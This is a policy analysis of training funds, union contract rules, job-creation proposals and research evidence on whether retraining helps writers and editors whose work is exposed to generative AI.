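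The allowance can be worth far more than the credit. A 45-year-old editor who earns S$5,000 a month would lose S$30,000 in pay during a six-month course. The allowance would cover S$15,000 of that, compared with S$4,500 from the credit. Freelancers can use the credit too, because it doesn't depend on having an employer. But the person who chooses the course also bears much of the risk that it won't lead to a job.

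#### Britain's plan for the creative industries

The Creative Industries Job Plan, published on 7 December 2026, covers the next three years. DCMS's *New jobs plan to open up opportunities in the creative industries* (2026) describes its main measures. The government is spending £9 million on a programme that gives people aged 11 to 24 work experience and introduces them to creative careers at school. It expects companies to contribute up to £27 million in kind. Creative industry experts will advise on new vocational qualifications.

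Companies' commitments are voluntary. *Creative industries receive new national workforce strategy* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that 33 companies have signed a charter to plan training with regional authorities in England. *DCMS unveils Creative Industries Jobs Plan* (Considine, 2026) reports that Amazon will invest another £4 million in its training schemes in 2027. That money is for film and television, so it will do little for people who edit text.

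In the foreword to DCMS's plan, the minister Ian Murray says that employers can struggle to find the skills they need and that many talented people face barriers to a creative career. The careers programme could help with the second problem, for example by giving work experience to a teenager who knows nobody in publishing, but it doesn't add jobs. Most British publishers expect to have no more staff in three to five years than they do now. If they are right, extra applicants will mostly compete for the same vacancies.

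The plan only partly addresses the recommendations of the researchers who audited the industries' skills. Creative PEC's *Major new study finds creative employers are ambitious for growth* (May 2026) recommended short courses on how each creative industry uses AI. It also recommended that the government fund networks for advanced technical skills, including AI, and that colleges and universities teach skills such as communication and planning as standard.

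Short courses for each industry would suit editors better than general AI training. A book editor could practise on AI drafts of the kind of book she edits, in which an experienced colleague had planted errors. But nearly 40 per cent of creative employers told the researchers that they couldn't afford to train staff, and the Job Plan only commits employers and the government to examining shorter apprenticeship courses.

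### Training for freelancers

Apprenticeships require an employer, so they exclude freelancers. Creative PEC recommended a separate package to help freelancers improve their skills and advance their careers. The Job Plan includes training for freelancers, better protections and two Freelance Champions, Leila D'Aronville and Lizzie Crump. DCMS's *New ‘Freelance Champions’ to put creative workers at the heart* (2026) had already announced their appointments in September.

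The champions speak within government for 703,000 freelancers and sit on the Creative Industries Council, according to *Freelance champions revealed at last* (2026) in The Freelance, a National Union of Journalists newsletter. They can argue for training or better contracts, but ministers decide. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) welcomes both appointments in *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026), but notes that it originally asked for a "Freelancer Commissioner". Parliament usually gives a commissioner legal powers, such as the Small Business Commissioner's power to look into complaints about late payment.

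ALCS also reports that median earnings among self-employed authors whose main occupation is writing fell by 38.2 per cent in real terms between its 2018 and 2022 surveys. The 2022 survey took place before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can't explain the fall, and authors are unlikely to have suddenly become less skilled. Training in AI would not address whatever was already lowering their incomes, such as smaller advances or less work during the pandemic.

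#### Funds that follow the worker

A portable training fund belongs to the worker and continues when a job or contract ends. In 2018 the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, proposed accounts of this kind, funded by workers, employers and the government. A freelancer has no employer, so clients would have to contribute instead.

France already has a shared fund of this kind for authors and artists, who pay in 0.35 per cent of their earnings. Publishers and others who pay them add 0.1 per cent. For an author who earns €20,000, the two contributions come to about €90 a year. A €900 course uses up ten years of those contributions, so the fund works only because most members don't take a course every year.

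A British fund would face the same problem of low incomes. Business Quarter reports that nearly three-quarters of freelancers in the cultural sector earn less than £25,000 a year from freelance work. If clients contributed 1 per cent of what they paid, the fund would receive less than £250 a year for each of them. Freelancers also lose income while they train. Someone who normally earns £160 a day gives up £800 to attend a five-day course, even if the course is free, and a small fund could not replace that income the way Singapore's allowance does.

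Portable funds solve the problem of access to training, but they help a writer only if someone will pay for the skills the course teaches. Freelancers with strong profiles on Upwork have lost some of their advantage, so another qualification may not bring in many more contracts.

### Union rules on how jobs change

Unions try to influence how employers use AI, instead of leaving workers to adapt to it. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, won some of the best-known rules after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Its contract with the studios, which ran until May 2026, contained these terms:

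- Text generated by AI did not count as literary or source material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio could not require a writer to use AI, but a writer could choose to if the studio agreed.
- A studio had to tell a writer if any material it handed over came from AI.

The first rule addressed falling pay for work on AI drafts. In the earlier example, a client who used to pay $100 for an article paid only $40 to have an AI draft corrected. Under a rule like the WGA's, the client would still owe $100, because the AI text would not count as a first draft. The writer could benefit from a useful draft without the client using a bad one as an excuse to pay less.

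The contract also set a minimum of three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes, for most television series with a writers' room. This protected jobs more directly than training can, but it could not stop studios from making fewer series or filming abroad.

#### A ruling against a newsroom

The union contract at Politico, an American news organisation, required management to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI that would substantially affect journalists' work. It also required human oversight of AI used in gathering news. In late 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by using two AI tools, one that published live summaries of political events and another that generated reports for subscribers.

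Such a rule creates demand for editing, because someone has to check what the AI produces. It also gives staff time to point out problems before their employer starts using a tool. But a rival without a union contract can publish unchecked summaries more cheaply. The rule will therefore protect jobs best where readers value accuracy enough to pay for it, or where most competitors accept similar terms.

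#### Who can bargain

Most freelance writers have no such contract. Freelancers in the United States who jointly set their prices risk breaking antitrust law. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would allow collective bargaining by many solo self-employed people, including some who find work through platforms. The AI Act, as reproduced by Eduverse, also leaves EU countries and unions free to agree stronger protections for workers when employers use AI.

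In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) has drafted a bill on AI and employment rights. It deals mainly with employers who use AI to make decisions about workers, such as whom to hire or dismiss, so it would offer less protection to a copywriter whose client uses AI to write. The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) reports that the MP John McDonnell said at a journalists' union meeting in June 2026 that campaigners were "not getting very far" towards firm commitments on legislation.

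### Creating jobs

Irwin and Brown report that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated the number of missing white-collar jobs, also warn that young workers could miss out on the experience they need to advance. A course is a poor substitute, because employers who ask for two years in a job want evidence that someone has done the work.

Paid placements deal with this problem more directly. The Job Plan mentions a programme that places young people from poorer backgrounds at British game studios for up to three months. Into Games (2026), the organisation that runs it, says the placements cost employers nothing, and argues that young people lack "a paid first role".

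A similar scheme could help publishers, although three months might not be enough. In the earlier example, a publisher lost £12,000 a year on a trainee editor because AI had taken over the simple work. If a public scheme paid the trainee's £30,000 salary for three months, the loss would fall to £4,500. To cover the whole loss, the scheme would have to pay the salary for nearly five months. At £12,000 each, the £9 million for the creative careers programme would support 750 trainees for a year. Some publishers would have hired a trainee anyway, so the scheme would create fewer than 750 additional jobs.

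#### Full employment instead of cash payments

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, wants the government to create jobs on a much larger scale. In a November 2026 essay that Irwin and Brown summarise, he argues that maintaining full employment should take priority over cash payments to people who have lost work. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas with unmet needs, such as caregiving, education and public services.

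Sperling argues that when employers compete for workers, people get more job offers and can demand better pay and conditions. This could help writers and editors even if none of the new jobs involved writing. A publisher that couldn't find an experienced editor at the salary it offered would have more reason to raise the salary or train a beginner.

The programme depends on AI producing large gains and on the government collecting enough of them in tax. AI could take work from writers without producing much tax revenue, for example if clients replace good articles with adequate ones that are only slightly cheaper overall. The government would then have to borrow, raise other taxes or create fewer jobs.

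The new jobs might also pay less than the old ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay in May 2024 at $34,900 for home health and personal care aides and $64,580 for high-school teachers. An editor on $77,920 who became a care aide would lose more than half of her income. As a teacher she would keep much more of it and make better use of her skills, but she would usually need a teaching qualification first. Even a programme that creates enough jobs would therefore need to train people for them.

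## Whether retraining helps workers exposed to AI

People who finish a training course often earn more than they did just before it, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Many enrol after losing a job or a big client, when their earnings are unusually low, and would have recovered anyway. Economists call this fall in earnings before training the "Ashenfelter dip".

For example, an editor who normally earns $18,000 a quarter loses a client and earns $12,000 in the quarter before she enrols in a retraining course. Afterwards she earns $17,000 a quarter, so the course seems to have added $5,000. But if similar editors who took no course recover to $16,500, it added only $500.

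Editors who retrain are hard to compare with those who don't, because people who enrol may be more determined or have more savings. Trainees also earn less during the course, so a study that ends too early would count their lost earnings but miss any later benefit.

Training can also move jobs from one person to another without creating any. If 20 equally good editors apply for ten vacancies, ten are hired whether or not any of them have taken a course. But if ten of them took a course and got seven of the jobs, comparing them with the other ten would suggest that the course raised employment from 30 to 70 per cent. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes a French experiment by Crépon and others that tested whether job-search help had this effect. Participants took many jobs from other applicants where unemployment was high, but not where it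 was low.

### What trainees from exposed jobs earned

The closest evidence on workers exposed to AI comes from courses funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US law on job training for people who have lost work or have low incomes. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of training between 2012 and 2023. The researchers collected records of more than 1.6 million periods of training, but most lacked the occupation codes they needed, which left 108,215.

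The researchers paired each trainee with someone who had received only help with job searching. Both people had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They also matched age, education, location and other characteristics as closely as they could. They did not match earlier earnings, but these were similar, which suggests that the pairs were alike in other ways too.

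In the three quarters after the programme, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches in 2010 prices, a gain of about 14 per cent. In dollars, this was roughly 25 per cent less than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for highly exposed occupations gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average trainee from an exposed job. That average includes some trainees who were aiming for exposed work, so those who avoided it probably gained more than $1,470.

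In a newer version of the study, which runs to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and less to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

These gains may be larger than workers can expect in today's job market. In the original study, they came mostly from the years when employers had the most trouble finding workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a completed course counts for more when employers have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, the same courses will help less while white-collar hiring is weak. However, a review by Card and others of more than 200 evaluations suggests that training programmes work better in weak job markets.

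Caseworkers decide who gets a WIOA training place, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and older trials of government training found no significant improvement in employment or earnings, according to Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*

Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million WIOA records. Only about 5 per cent were of people who received any training, and most of the rest were of people who received other help. Where the records were complete enough, 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry, so few moved into less automatable work. Older participants had worse results, and people in apprenticeships had the best. The records have no comparison group, so they can't show whether apprenticeships caused the better results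 or attracted stronger candidates. Jacobs and Canedy also measured how routine the work was, which is a poor guide to what generative AI can do.

#### A ranking that includes the media

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well people who leave them retrain for work more exposed to AI. Arts, design and media was one of only three groups with a positive score, along with law and computing. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025), Karen Ni, one of the researchers, describes these groups as highly retrainable.

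Writers have less reason for optimism given how the score is calculated, because a positive score means that people from the arts and media moved into more exposed work, but they may not have earned more by doing so. The formula multiplies how much further trainees moved towards exposed work than their matches did by how much more their earnings grew. The earnings figure is scaled from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, so it can't be negative. If results range from −20 to +30 per cent, trainees whose earnings grew 5 per cent less than their matches' still get 0.3.

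### What works in randomised trials

The best results come from sector-based programmes, which train people for a particular industry where employers are hiring. Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants. The table shows how much more people earned if they were randomly offered a place on a programme. The figures include people who were offered a place but never attended, so the gain for those who did attend was probably larger.

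| Evaluation | Main fields | Effect in year 2 | Latest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental work | +14% | +12% after about six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | IT, health care, construction, manufacturing | +29% | No later data |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | +39% | +34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative | +15% in year 11 |

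Project Quest's training could last up to three years, so an evaluation that stopped after two would have called it a failure.

Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs rather than more employment. WorkAdvance raised the share of people whose latest job was in the target industry from 21 to 45 per cent. Its most successful provider, Per Scholas in New York, trained people for IT jobs and raised their second-year earnings by 26 per cent. On average, each participant cost $4,459 more than someone in the comparison group and earned $28,661 more over five years.

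Another New York provider, St. Nick's Alliance, used the same model to train people for pest control and environmental clean-up. More of them found work in those fields, but their earnings hardly changed, because those jobs paid about as much as the ones they would have had anyway. A course for copywriters could also fail to raise earnings, even if all its graduates found copywriting work at today's rates.

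The successful programmes have three features in common:

- **Screening.** Providers tested applicants' reading and maths and interviewed them before the lottery, so the comparison is fair but applies only to people who passed.
- **Links with employers.** Staff asked local employers which skills they needed, helped trainees find jobs and stayed in touch after they started.
- **Recognised credentials.** At Per Scholas, access to the programme raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8 to 54 per cent.

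Katz and colleagues can't say exactly how much each feature contributes. Two WorkAdvance providers initially placed many participants in jobs before training them, then switched to training first because early results were disappointing. Gains were larger after the switch, but the difference could be due to chance.

A publishing programme could copy the first two features quite easily by testing applicants' editing and asking publishers what they need. Credentials would be harder to copy, since clients rarely require editors to have a certificate, and a freelancer's education now counts for less on Upwork.

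### Paying people to take a new job sooner

Workers who lost jobs to foreign competition are a closer parallel to workers exposed to AI than low-income trainees are, since many had years of experience in a shrinking trade. The United States helped them through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which many people regard as a failure. Jacobs and Canedy cite research suggesting that the program's retraining can take years to benefit workers, while its wage insurance may have raised short-run employment and long-run earnings.

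Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. An editor who moved from a $78,000 job to a $60,000 one in university administration would receive $9,000 a year if the scheme covered half the loss. She could start earning right away while learning the new job, instead of spending months on a course for a job that might not exist. Wage insurance would be harder to run for freelancers, who have no previous salary to insure and could report lower earnings by working less.

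### Who could cope with losing a job

High exposure does less harm to people who can easily find other work or live on savings while they look. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 300 occupations, covering 92 per cent of US workers, on this capacity to adapt. The score combines savings, age, how many jobs are nearby and how well skills transfer to other occupations, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

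Exposure to AI and capacity to adapt tend to rise together. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Only 3.3 million combine high exposure with low capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. This last figure depends heavily on the method, since Manning and Aguirre put it at 6.1 million in a January version that covered more occupations.

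Employed writers and editors probably belong to the larger, better-placed group. Their median pay is about 50 per cent above the median for all US occupations, which makes it easier to save, and they can use their skills in public relations, teaching or administration. But AI is also changing some of the jobs their skills transfer to, such as marketing and market research. Their options also depend on location, because an editor in a small town whose only newspaper has closed may have no employers nearby, whereas one in New York has many.

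An occupation's average can also be badly wrong for an individual. A 58-year-old copy editor with a paid-off house has savings but little time to recover the cost of retraining. A 30-year-old freelancer has time but perhaps only a month's rent in the bank. The score measures how well workers could cope with losing a job, but not whether training would help them find another.

### What short AI courses at work change

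Most writers and editors who get any AI training will get a few hours of it from an employer. There is fairly good evidence that these courses increase AI use, but little evidence that they improve the work or raise pay.

Google's *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* describes a pilot with 1,700 British workers in which a few hours of training doubled daily use of AI. Many participants had wanted reassurance that their employer allowed it. CNN (2025) reported that the share of women over 55 who used AI every week rose from 17 to 56 per cent within three months. These are before-and-after figures from a time when AI use was growing quickly everywhere, so some of these women would have started without the course. Google also benefits from wider use because it sells AI tools.

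Telling people that AI is useful does not seem to be enough to get them to use it. In an experiment in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard told workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their jobs. The workers changed their minds about ChatGPT but hardly used it more, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Who uses ChatGPT?* (2024).

Denmark also has the best data on pay. The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages* reports that by late 2024, 30 per cent of surveyed employees in exposed occupations had taken part in AI training. Sixty-four per cent had used chatbots at work, rising to 83 per cent where employers encouraged it. Users saved an average of only 2.8 per cent of their working time, about an hour a week. In a 2026 version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard rule out effects larger than 2 per cent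 on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Employers were not chosen at random to offer training, so these figures can't isolate its effect.

Training may need to cover how a whole organisation works. Antoine Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises a randomised trial with 515 start-ups. All received the same AI models and training, but those that also learned where AI fitted into their business did better. For instance, a publisher gains little from editors drafting faster if every page still waits a week for legal approval.

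In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. How much people improved with the model depended on how well they could question it and filter and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Anand and Idan recommend brief training in these skills but did not test it. The only aid they tested was a map of the subject's concepts, which narrowed the differences between people.

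*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that may provide firmer answers. The researchers planned to assign about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to AI training, encouraging emails, both or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools, and the researchers will check whether use lasts into the eighth week. The trial should show whether short courses change habits, but sending more messages may not lead to better reports or higher pay.

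### How far this applies to mid-career writers and editors

Most people in the sector-based trials had low incomes and no degree. They gained because the programmes got them into industries where employers had seldom considered people like them. An editor with a degree and a salary of $77,920 already earns more than most of those jobs pay, so successful retraining may mean that she avoids a pay cut.

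An employed editor who took a six-month full-time course would lose about $39,000 in salary. If the course raised her pay by 14 per cent, as in the WIOA study, she would need about three and a half years to earn that back. The cost would be half as large if she had already lost her job and would otherwise have taken three months to find another at the same salary. It therefore makes more sense to train part-time while employed and full-time after losing a job.

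There is almost no evidence on whether retraining helps freelancers. The WIOA study and the WorkAdvance trial both rely mainly on earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance, which exclude self-employment income. Hyman and colleagues also include only people with reported earnings in every quarter they examined, so their main results would exclude an editor who took a course and went back to freelancing full-time.

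General AI courses look like a poor way for freelancers to find new work. Oduro and Akanegbu's policy brief *(404) Job Not Found* (2026) describes American workers who take online AI courses and bootcamps to help them get hired, but find only short-term, badly paid jobs.

The WIOA results suggest that writers and editors who want to leave the trade should train for work that AI affects less, such as teaching or care. Judging by the sector trials, the new field should also pay well and have employers who are hiring. These aims conflict for many editors, because the less exposed jobs that are easiest to enter often pay much less.

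#### Keeping up with the tools

Workers can recover the time they spend on a short AI course before the tools change. If an eight-hour course saved an editor the Danish average of about an hour a week, she would recover the time in eight weeks. At the same rate, she would need more than eight years to recover the time spent on a 12-week full-time course in particular AI tools, and the tools would have changed many times by then. Longer courses therefore need to teach skills that stay useful, such as how to check a claim against its source or how to do a different job.

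Training providers can adapt if they keep in close contact with employers. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later. The earlier programme raised trainees' second-year earnings by 35 per cent and the later one by 26 per cent. But Per Scholas had years to make that change, while a course on AI editing tools might need revising several times a year.

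Evaluations adapt even more slowly. *Using Generative AI Well*, a University of Zurich trial, is testing whether a 90-minute AI workshop helps Swiss school-leavers find apprenticeships. It began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. By the time the final results appear, the pupils will probably be using quite different tools from those in the workshop.
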